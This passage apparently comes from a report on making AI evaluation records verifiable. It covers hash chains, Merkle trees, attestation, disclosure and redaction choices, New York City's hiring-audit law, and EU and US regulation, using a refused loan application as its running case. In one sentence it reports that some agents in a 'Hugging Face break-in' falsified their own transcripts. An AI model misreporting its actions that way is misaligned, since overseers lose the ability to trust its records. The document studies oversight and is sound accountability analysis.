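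**Time stamp.** A dishonest signer can write a new record and put an old date on it. To prevent this, the provider sends the file's hash to an independent time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs both. The authority never sees the file. The time stamp shows that the file existed by that time, but not that it was accurate or new. If the bank waits until December to get a time stamp for its October log, it could have edited the log in the meantime.

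In a chain of hashes, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The bank could hide the edit by recalculating every later hash, unless an outsider already has one of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with hashes but relies on Amazon to run the system honestly. This becomes a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute, as the bank is in the loan case.

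**Merkle tree.** With a simple chain, proving that the first of October's 20,000 entries belongs to the log takes 19,999 further hashes, or about 640 kilobytes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, needs far fewer. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

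```
              root
            /      \
          AB        CD
         /  \      /  \
        A    B    C    D
        |    |    |    |
        1    2    3    4     (log entries)
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the bank gives the applicant the entry and the hashes D and AB. The applicant's software hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If this root matches the one the bank gave an outsider earlier, entry 3 was in the log at that time and nobody has changed it since.

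The proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree below the root. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and 2¹⁵ is 32,768, a log of 20,000 entries has 15 levels:

⌈log₂ 20,000⌉ = 15 hashes, and 15 × 32 bytes = 480 bytes

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. The applicant doesn't see anybody else's entry. However, someone could guess a short entry by hashing every likely value, so the bank should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. When the bank has to delete an applicant's data, it can delete the entry and the random number but leave the hash in the tree, so the other proofs still work.

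### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees on a large scale for years. Browsers confirm that a website is genuine by checking its certificate, which an approved company issues. If one of these companies issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. The approved companies therefore submit certificates to public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested. In September 2015, Google found one for google.com that Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued without permission.

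*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how people can check certificate logs. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed time stamp. The holder can later request proof that the certificate is in the log's tree. A second proof shows that a later version of the tree still contains all the entries from an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order.

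A dishonest log could still show one tree to the website owner and another to everyone else. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to trust the log to some extent. One remedy is to publish the root where everyone sees the same copy. From 1995, the time-stamping company Surety printed a hash each week in the classified advertisements of The New York Times.

The loan case lacks two things that make Certificate Transparency work. Major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, so companies have a strong reason to log them. Website owners also know which certificates they requested and can compare them with the log. A bank can send a refusal without logging it, and the applicant has no list to compare with the log. The bank could at least print the entry's number and hash on the refusal letter, so that the applicant can check whether the entry has changed.

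*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to any signed statement, including bills of materials and audit reports. An independent service checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. If the document is confidential, the statement's author can submit a hash instead of the full text. Each statement also has a subject identifier, so a reader can look up everything that different companies have registered about "assistant-2.3", including corrections. But if the tester registers its report under "loan-assistant-v2.3", the search will miss it, so the companies have to agree on the identifier first.

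### Verifying models and test results

The same methods can show whether a model has been altered. In June 2025, the industry group OpenSSF (2025) published a format in which a developer lists every file of a model with its hash and signs the list. NVIDIA signs models in this format just before it publishes them in its catalogue. People who download a signed model can check that its files are complete and unaltered. The loan assistant's provider can't make this check because it gets only the model's answers, not its files.

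*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link a test result to the exact model in use. The developer and the tester upload the encrypted model and test to a protected part of a computer that neither can look into. The computer runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test questions and the test code. When customers later use the model, similar hardware checks that its hash is the same. This would catch a company that tested one model and deployed another. It would catch the new payslip reader only if the hardware checked the whole assistant, not just the model.

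The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to fit into memory, about 100 times more slowly than an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, which seems to leave out the cost of the protection itself. The researchers expect better hardware to reduce the extra cost to about five times. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker.

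Compression brings back the original problem of testing one version of a model and deploying another. The researchers suggest that a developer could have a compressed model tested and then deploy the full one, with signed proof that the compressed model was made from the full one. But the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the full model scored 58.9% with a somewhat different setup, and the two could differ as much in a dangerous ability.

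An auditor can also check a result without special hardware. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how to leave most of the work to the company while still catching it if it lies. Suppose the provider claims 88% accuracy, but the truth is 83%. The auditor picks 2,000 new applications at random, and the provider reports for each one whether the assistant decided it correctly. To reach 88%, the provider has to falsify about 5% of these marks. The auditor then checks 60 of the 2,000 at random. The chance of missing every false mark is

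0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching the provider. An auditor working alone would have to mark roughly 500 applications to be as sure. In general, if the auditor wants to detect an exaggeration of size g, the number of applications to mark grows with 1/g rather than 1/g². The auditor still has to collect the larger sample, though, and the provider must not change the assistant during the check.

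The savings depend on the provider and the auditor agreeing about the right answers. If they sometimes mark the same case differently, the researchers' method works only when g is more than twice their average disagreement. The underwriters in the loan test disagreed on 8% of applications. If the provider and the auditor disagreed as often, the method could detect only exaggerations of more than 16 percentage points, so it would be no use in the loan test. The method suits tests with clear answers, such as whether a program runs.

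### What can still be missing

A log can be missing something important even if every entry in it is unaltered. Numbering the entries reveals a deletion in the middle, but not the removal of the last 50. To make both kinds of deletion detectable, the bank can send the day's root and number of entries to an outside party every night. The bank then has less than a day to tamper with new entries undetected.

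| Problem | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Someone deleted an entry from the middle of the log | A missing number, or a root that doesn't match the outsider's copy |
| Someone removed the last entries | The outsider's record of how many there were |
| The software never logged a refusal | The applicant's letter, or a bill from the developer for more requests than the log contains |
| A company registered a test but didn't report it | The plan in the register |
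| A company ran a test without registering it | Nothing in these records; perhaps a witness |
| The payslip reader recorded the wrong income | The original payslip |

Registering a test in advance helps prevent selective reporting only if the register is hard to get around. Many AI tests are cheap to run, so a company can run one privately, look at the result and then register the same test as if it were new.

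A company that keeps its plan confidential by registering only the plan's hash could register ten plans with different pass marks and later reveal only the one that fits the result. The register therefore has to show how many plans each company has registered, and the company should have to reveal all of them eventually. For similar reasons, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journal reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested and whether they shared the model and prompts in advance.

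The date of registration matters too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, had a publicly registered plan and lists where the study departed from it, which is good practice. The paper notes that the registration's time stamp is earlier than the paper's release, but a time stamp earlier than the researchers' first look at the data would be stronger evidence. AI journals and conferences did not require registration as of October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

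None of these methods can show that a record was true when someone wrote it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified their own transcripts, and a hash taken afterwards would have shown only that the false version hadn't changed since. A log entry with a misread income could also pass every check in this section. The bank would find the mistake only by comparing the entry with the payslip, so it should lodge the payslip's hash as well as the log's.

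## Deciding what to publish and what to restrict

A hash can protect a payslip from tampering, but a reader can't learn what is on the payslip from the hash. Whoever holds a record therefore has to decide who may read which parts of it.

### Deciding field by field

Most records mix harmless fields with sensitive ones, so it is easier to decide about one field at a time. The holder can ask who needs the field, what harm publication could do, and whether a less revealing version would serve the same readers. Publication could help people misuse the system, spoil a test, expose personal data or give away a trade secret. For the loan assistant, the answers might look like this:

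| Field | Who needs it | Harm from publication | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals that were wrong (35%) | Applicants, banks, regulators | None of the four | The figure and the counts behind it |
| Name of whoever paid the tester | Everyone | None | The name |
| Result for each test application | Banks comparing versions, researchers | Someone might recognise an applicant | Results with codes and broad job categories |
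| The assistant's standing instructions | Tester, regulator | Applicants could word their documents to suit; rivals could copy them | A description of what the assistant considers, and a hash of the exact text |
| A trick that gets forged payslips accepted | Provider, banks | Fraud | The existence of the weakness, once the provider has fixed it |

Bad publicity doesn't justify withholding the 35% result, though the provider would probably prefer to keep it private. ISED recommends being as open as possible by default and giving more detail for riskier systems. Under that default, the holder has to justify withholding a field. Each restriction should have a review date because the reason for it can stop applying, as it does when the provider fixes the payslip trick.

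### Three audiences, and who they leave out

ISED's guide distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand a result, without details that would help someone misuse the system. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. The system's developer or owner may need the full details of any weakness to fix it.

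The order in which people learn something can matter too. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems, and the two companies later published accounts of what they had improved.

Some test questions should be withheld from the developer as well as the public, because a developer that has them can train its next model on them. ISED suggests that impartial outsiders keep some questions back and use them as a control. Suppose a tester writes 500 invented loan applications to test an AI assistant, publishes 400 and keeps 100 secret. A year later, a new version of the assistant gets 95% of the published ones right but only 86% of the secret ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, this 9-point gap probably means that the developer trained the assistant on the published applications or very similar ones. A gap of 4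 points could easily be due to chance.

Testers still disagree about how many test questions to keep private. ISED thinks a large share must stay private, because a developer can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. But outsiders can then examine only a small part of the test, which makes it harder for them to criticise.

The refused applicant doesn't fit any of the three audiences. The personal data in the log entry for application A-20418 is a good reason to withhold the entry from the public, but not from the applicant. The bank could remove the employee's code and give the applicant the rest.

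### Substitutes for full disclosure

A summary is the easiest substitute to produce, and its value depends on who chose the contents. "The assistant decided 88% of test applications correctly" is a true summary of the outside tester's report, but it omits the finding that 35% of refusals were wrong. Readers would at least know what to ask for if the summary came with a list of the omitted fields.

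One sample test item shows what kind of task the system faced, but it can mislead if the company picks an unusually hard or relevant one. Under STREAM, a report therefore earns full credit only if it states how typical the sample is. The example report by McCaslin and colleagues includes a question about modifying a pathogen, with the dangerous parts blacked out. It gives the question's difficulty (harder than about 54% of the test) and describes what is missing, such as four steps of a procedure totalling about 600 words, so readers can see how much detail the test required without learning the procedure.

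Marking a redaction and giving the reason is much better than silently omitting material, because readers then know something is missing and can challenge the reason. For a dataset too dangerous to release, ISED recommends describing how its makers built and checked it, and possibly including some invented examples.

In third-party attestation, an independent party reads material that the public can't see and makes a statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues do not mark a company down for omitting sensitive details if the company confirms that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party makes a statement about them. A statement such as "We have received the assistant's instructions" is worth very little. A more useful one would be "We read the complete instructions for version 2.3 on 4 September. They do not mention nationality or address. The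 provider paid us for two days' work." Readers of the second statement still have to trust the signatory, but they know what the signatory checked.

Under supervised access, outsiders examine the material under conditions set by its holder. METR's investigators did this at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, and their report would have been far less informative if they had received only a summary. Governments can negotiate regular access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release.

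The trusted body mainly uses such access to answer its own questions. The centre's agreements concern national security and reflect directives from the secretary of commerce, so they are unlikely to help someone refused a loan. The body can also change. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials.

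### Asking questions of data that stays put

A researcher may not need to see data to study it. In March 2026 CAISI, a centre at NIST, signed an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for doing this. They will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test has to stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the planned research but gives no results.

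The work will use OpenMined's PySyft program. Typically, the data owner gives a researcher a fake dataset with the same columns as the real one. The researcher writes an analysis and tests it on the fake data. The owner then reads the code, runs it on the real data and sends back only the answer. In the loan case, a university could compare error rates across five banks without receiving any loan applications.

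The answers can still give away secrets. Suppose a researcher asks a bank for the average monthly income of 500 applicants and gets 2,400.00 euros. The researcher then asks for the average without one particular applicant and gets 2,401.90 euros. Subtracting the totals reveals that applicant's income:

500 × 2,400.00 − 499 × 2,401.90 ≈ 1,452 euros

The true figure was 1,450, and the small difference comes from rounding. The bank could prevent this by adding a random error of about 5 euros to each average. The averages would remain useful, but the subtraction would multiply the errors by about 500, so the result would typically be wrong by thousands of euros. The bank also has to limit the number of questions, because a researcher could cancel out the errors by asking the same question many times.

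This method suits questions the researcher can specify in advance. It would have been a poor way to discover that the payslip reader had skipped page 4, which someone noticed by reading the log.

### Public readers and what they need to do

People usually read these records for a specific purpose. A loan applicant who wants to contest a decision needs the log entry, the lending rule, the error rate for refusals and an address for complaints, but not the other 499 test results.

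A journalist checking the provider's claim of "independently tested, 88% accurate" needs to know who paid the tester, which version they tested, whether there were other tests, and that approving everyone would have been right 80% of the time. The journalist also needs a dated copy that the provider can't quietly replace, and preferably a contact at the testing firm.

A researcher who wants to pool tests from several providers needs permission to reuse the individual results. The results also need to be in files that software can read easily, rather than PDFs, and the files need to use the same job categories.

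The Evaluation Cards tool by Reuel and colleagues opens in a plain-language summary view, and anyone can switch to the research view. If two test scores conflict, the research view shows the size of the gap and the settings that differ, such as the temperature, while the summary shows a short caution instead. The summary also explains what each test measures, its main weakness and its intended use, but replaces the scoring details with "Higher scores rank higher."

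There is little evidence yet that these views help. Of the 12 people the researchers interviewed, one considered the tool better than other ways of reviewing results, and another called the time it saved "huge". But the researchers used the same interviews to design and refine the tool, and they interviewed no loan applicants or journalists. Systematic usability tests are still to come. A simple test would show each view of the loan assistant's record to a different group of 100 people and ask them whether the assistant is fit to refuse applicants by itself.

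Neither view can supply the settings that most of the test results in the collection lack.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to control bias in hiring software largely by making employers publish test results. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021 and the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers hire or promote people. An employer that uses one must get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, post the results and tell applicants about the tool.

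The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The law relies on applicants, journalists and regulators to respond to the published results.

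For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. Consumer Reports, one of the study's partners, explains in *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* that the aim was to find out how useful New York City's law was to job seekers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Finding even the published audits was often slow and difficult.

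PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* went further than the evidence when it reported that only 18 of the 391 employers had complied. Some of the rest may not use such tools, and some may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore justify publishing nothing by saying that its managers make the real decisions. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

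Nearly all the posted audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really be that fair, but an employer with a bad result has an obvious incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. Bad results could therefore be missing from the published audits, just as some antidepressant trials were missing from the published research.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective audit system. The law's key terms were unclear, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and software companies. The researchers also criticised the assumption behind the law, since an employer can keep using a tool after publishing results that show bias.

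### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It described enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

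Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. We can infer very little from that number about how many employers broke the law, because applicants can't complain about software they have never heard of. People who did try to complain could also have trouble reaching the right office. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), RiskTemplate's guide for employers, reports that the city correctly routed only 3 of the audit's 12 test calls.

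The guide also reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies. These are only possible violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city, but the gap suggests that the department often missed problems in the companies it reviewed. An enforcement agency most needs to find employers that don't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, and the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular difficulty in these cases.

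Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they are unlikely to deter an employer that doesn't expect to be checked. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DLA Piper. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. A bill that Hoodline describes would add an office with an online complaint portal.

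More inspectors would help, but employers would still decide whether the law covers them. The city's own records have a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city still relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

A better law would make every large employer file a short statement in one public register, even if the statement was "We use no such tool" or "We use one but consider it exempt, because a manager reads every application." Inspectors could then check these statements and punish false ones. In Europe, the AI models were public, so researchers could list 46 that seemed to lack a training-data summary. Nobody can make a similar list of New York employers without knowing which ones use the tools.

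### The dispute over secrecy

Developers have their best case for secrecy when publication would help an attacker. A full account of how a tester got past a model's safeguards could help others do it again, and ISED agrees that the public version should leave out these instructions. Developers also argue that rivals could copy their methods, and that a company may write less down if it has to publish everything. Some of the information belongs to other companies. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures required by law, but this exception may not cover details a developer could choose to leave out (Martinez, 2025).

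SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, lets developers redact the safety documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

Critics reply that exceptions this broad can defeat the rule. The company with the most to hide decides what is a secret, and readers can't judge a redaction without seeing the redacted text. The scope of the exceptions is also uncertain. The only trade secrets the law names are the developer's own, but Martinez expects developers to argue that other laws require them to remove their suppliers' trade secrets too. It is unclear what justification would be enough, or how much they could remove.

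Past cases also support the critics. McCaslin and colleagues, who defend some secrecy themselves, cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. New York's experience is less dramatic but perhaps more relevant. Companies there decided for themselves whether they were exempt, which left the public with very few audits, even though most of the employers may have complied with the law.

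Much of the disagreement over what to publish disappears once people discuss particular fields in a record. A developer can keep the wording of an attack secret and publish how often it succeeded. A provider can keep its instructions to a loan assistant private and publish the number of qualified applicants the assistant refused. A company that calls such a result a trade secret should have to explain what a rival could copy from it.

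The critics are right that a company shouldn't be the only judge of which fields remain secret. SB 53 requires companies to keep the full text but does not require anyone outside the company to compare it with the published version. STREAM adds an outside reader, but it is voluntary and the company can choose the reader. A state office could combine the two approaches by checking a random sample of each company's redactions against the full text. If a company made many redactions and a fifth were unjustified, a sample of ten would include at least one unjustified redaction about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

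## Using the records in regulation

Regulators can demand records that the public never sees, but in Europe companies will hand over most of them only when an authority has a reason to ask.

### When the European rules apply

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include the loan assistant, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The December 2027 date applies to credit assessment (National Law Review). Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), but since August 2026 they have had to tell customers when a chatbot is serving them.

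The refusal in October 2026 therefore came before the high-risk rules applied. Even after December 2027, the rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, so the bank could keep using version 2.3 for years without having to comply. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The exemption gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged, though AI products change so often that many will probably lose it quickly. Meanwhile, the applicant can turn to a data protection authority, which can already order the bank to hand over information about how it used personal data.

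Suppose the new rules are in force and the provider releases version 3.0, with a new language model, in January 2028. In April the assistant skips an unreadable page and the bank refuses another applicant, who complains to the authority that supervises AI systems used by banks.

### What the authority already has

The provider has to enter the assistant in an EU register before selling it. The entry covers the assistant's purpose, the kind of data it uses, the countries where it is on sale and the instructions for use, but not test results.

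The bank doesn't have to register, because only public-sector deployers do. But a bank that uses AI to judge creditworthiness must assess how this could affect people's rights and send the results to the authority. That assessment is useful in a dispute because it describes how staff are supposed to check the recommendations. The authority also receives reports of any serious incidents the provider recognised.

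Nobody has to send the authority a test report. For credit systems, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, and no outside body approves the system first. The authority may well not read the evidence until someone complains.

A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is meant for a sensitive use, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider still registers the system and names the legal condition it relies on, but the Digital Omnibus removed the short summary of its reasons from the register entry, so outsiders can't see why the provider thinks the condition applies. New York City requires even less of employers that consider themselves exempt. The loan assistant can't use the exemption, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

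### What the authority can demand

The most important record is the technical documentation, a file that the provider must complete before release and keep up to date. It describes the system's purpose and versions, how the provider built it, where the training data came from, and how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. It also contains dated and signed test reports, a list of changes and the monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for that plan, only three months before the duties begin.

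The provider keeps this file for ten years after the system goes on the market, but logs must be kept for at least six months. An authority that opened a case in 2030 might be able to read every test of version 3.0 but find no record of the decision in April 2028. Applicants therefore have reason to complain early, when the logs are more likely to still exist.

The European Commission's *Article 74*, a consolidated text from July 2026, contains the main powers of access. According to the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, providers must give authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing, by remote connection where appropriate. Authorities can get source code only if they show that they need it to judge compliance and that they have exhausted checks based on the other material or found them insufficient.

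Authorities have had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, but in practice an authority can use them only once its government has set it up, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out.

The loan assistant's provider may not be able to answer every question, because another company trained the language model. The two companies therefore need a written agreement on what information and technical access the provider will get. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Developers who give away software components under an open licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

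Equality bodies can also get machine-readable records by asking the AI authority. This could help people such as the 60 applicants with foreign payslips.

If the model's developer had also made the assistant, the EU's AI Office would supervise the assistant instead of a national authority. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Office can order a company to retain documents, enter its premises and copy its records, and question its staff. It can fine a company that refuses an inspection up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal.

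### Checking one record against another

An authority learns most by comparing records that different people made for different purposes. In the April case, it might find the following:

| Record | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's rights assessment: "staff read every file before refusing" | Review times in the log | Staff accepted 900 refusals without opening a document |
| Test reports in the technical documentation | Version numbers in the log | The provider tested the payslip reader only with version 2.3 |
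| Description of the training data | The bank's figures on its applicants | 3% of the training files came from self-employed people, but 15% of applicants are self-employed |
| Monitoring plan | Monitoring results | The plan promised monthly checks, and the bank made two in a year |

None of these findings proves that the missing page caused the refusal. To test whether it did, the authority could search the log for similar cases. Suppose the bank decided 20,000 applications in April and refused 5,000. The assistant had skipped a page in 300 of the 20,000 applications, and the bank refused 165 of those 300 (55%). It refused 24.5% of the other applications. At that rate, it would have refused about 74 of the 300, or about 91 fewer than it did.

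The missing pages may not explain all 91. People who send handwritten accounts may have lower or less regular incomes, so the bank might have refused many of them anyway. The authority could have the 165 applications rerun with the missing figures typed in. If the assistant now recommended approval for 80 of them, the authority would have strong evidence of a fault and a list of 80 people to contact.

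Agreement between records can be misleading if one comes from the other. If the provider calculates its monitoring results from the bank's log, both will contain the same misread income. The applicant's original payslip and the developer's invoices are better checks because neither depends on the log.

### What the authority can order

If the assistant breaks the rules and puts people's rights at risk, the authority can order the provider to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, usually within 15 working days at most. The authority can also require changes to a system that follows every rule but still presents a risk. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Giving an authority false or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which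 gives companies some reason not to alter their records before handing them over.

The authority can't use these powers to make the bank grant the loan.

### The Model Report

The company that trained the language model has separate duties. If its model is among the most powerful, the AI Act requires the company to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this, and developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a Model Report. Most of the large developers signed in 2025, but Meta declined.

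The Model Report describes the model and its versions, the results of risk tests, the safeguards, the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable, and what would make those reasons invalid. The developer includes any reports by independent testers, or explains why there are none. For each relevant test, it supplies at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random choice improves on the single sample question in STREAM because the developer can't pick the example that suits it.

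The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to submit the full report. Developers of the most capable models update their reports at least every six months. The public gets a summary at most.

A Model Report would help little in the loan case, because it goes to the AI Office rather than the bank's supervisor and covers catastrophic risks rather than problems like unreadable payslips. Still, it could list the versions of the model on sale, which would help show whether the developer had changed the model behind the assistant.

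### State laws and yearly audits in America

The main American laws on frontier AI also apply to developers of the most advanced models, so they would not cover the loan assistant's provider or the bank. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act requires similar frameworks from 1 January 2027.

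Neither approach gives the state much to compare with the published text. SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 74, which gives authorities full access to documentation and data. The state can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but it may not learn of the breach without a whistleblower or an incident.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which begin in 2028, should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, though their value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see.

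Congress may add federal rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

### What an auditor can learn from records

An auditor with good records can learn a lot without running the system. In the loan case, the auditor could recalculate the 88% accuracy from the 500 individual results, confirm that the provider approved the test plan before seeing the results, and check that the report covers the version on sale.

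The auditor can also check whether a company follows its own procedures. Suppose the provider made 40 changes to the assistant in a year, and 4 of them lacked the required safety approval. An auditor who examines 20 changes at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four:

1 − (20 × 19 × 18 × 17)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.95

This works only if the list of 40 changes is complete. If the provider left the four unapproved changes off the list, the auditor would find nothing wrong, however many files they read. Records also can't show how the assistant would handle an application unlike any in the test, or whether a tester tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Someone has to test the system to answer these questions.

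Financial auditors learned a similar lesson from Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its balance sheet turned out not to exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank that supposedly held much of the money. Someone auditing a bank's AI system could avoid this mistake by asking the model's developer and the credit agency directly how many requests they received, and comparing their answers with the bank's log.

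In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should have deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deliberate deception. Stating the level in any audit report would help readers distinguish an auditor who read selected documents for a week from one who questioned staff and ran tests.

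### How a format gains legal force

A reporting format usually starts as a voluntary proposal. NIST's templates for documenting datasets and models are one of its "zero drafts", complete texts that the US committee, and perhaps later ISO and IEC, can start from. The resulting standard becomes binding only if a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. Texas, for example, gives companies accused of breaking its AI law a defence if they have substantially followed NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar one.

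In the EU's more formal process, the European Commission asks European standards bodies to write a standard, and their committee drafts it, invites public comments and puts it to a vote. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the law, which authorities can still overturn by showing that the company breaks the rules.

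The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. Lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI. A company that dislikes the duties therefore has a reason not to speed up the committee's work, whether or not any company has acted on it.

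The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its systems. The loan assistant's provider could use it to show that its procedures are suitable, but not that its logs or accuracy are good enough. The standards for logs and accuracy were still unfinished in October.

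For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested a standard by then. It compares the Code of Practice to a harmonised standard, but following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

A committee called JTC 21 writes the AI Act standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the committee and that the public can't find out who its experts work for. The European Commission replied that it didn't know who they work for either. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

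The Commission cites a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This is some evidence against the complaint, but the results are on a platform that requires a login. "Independent" experts could also include consultants with industry clients, which is why the campaign group wants consultants to name their clients. Membership shares also don't measure influence, since a large company can pay several people to attend every meeting.

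The Commission argues that strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good reason to let them take part, but it doesn't justify hiding whom they work for. The Commission also pays for some of the opposing expertise. Its grants for standards work, not just on AI, include an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 a year for the trade union confederation ETUC.

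On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

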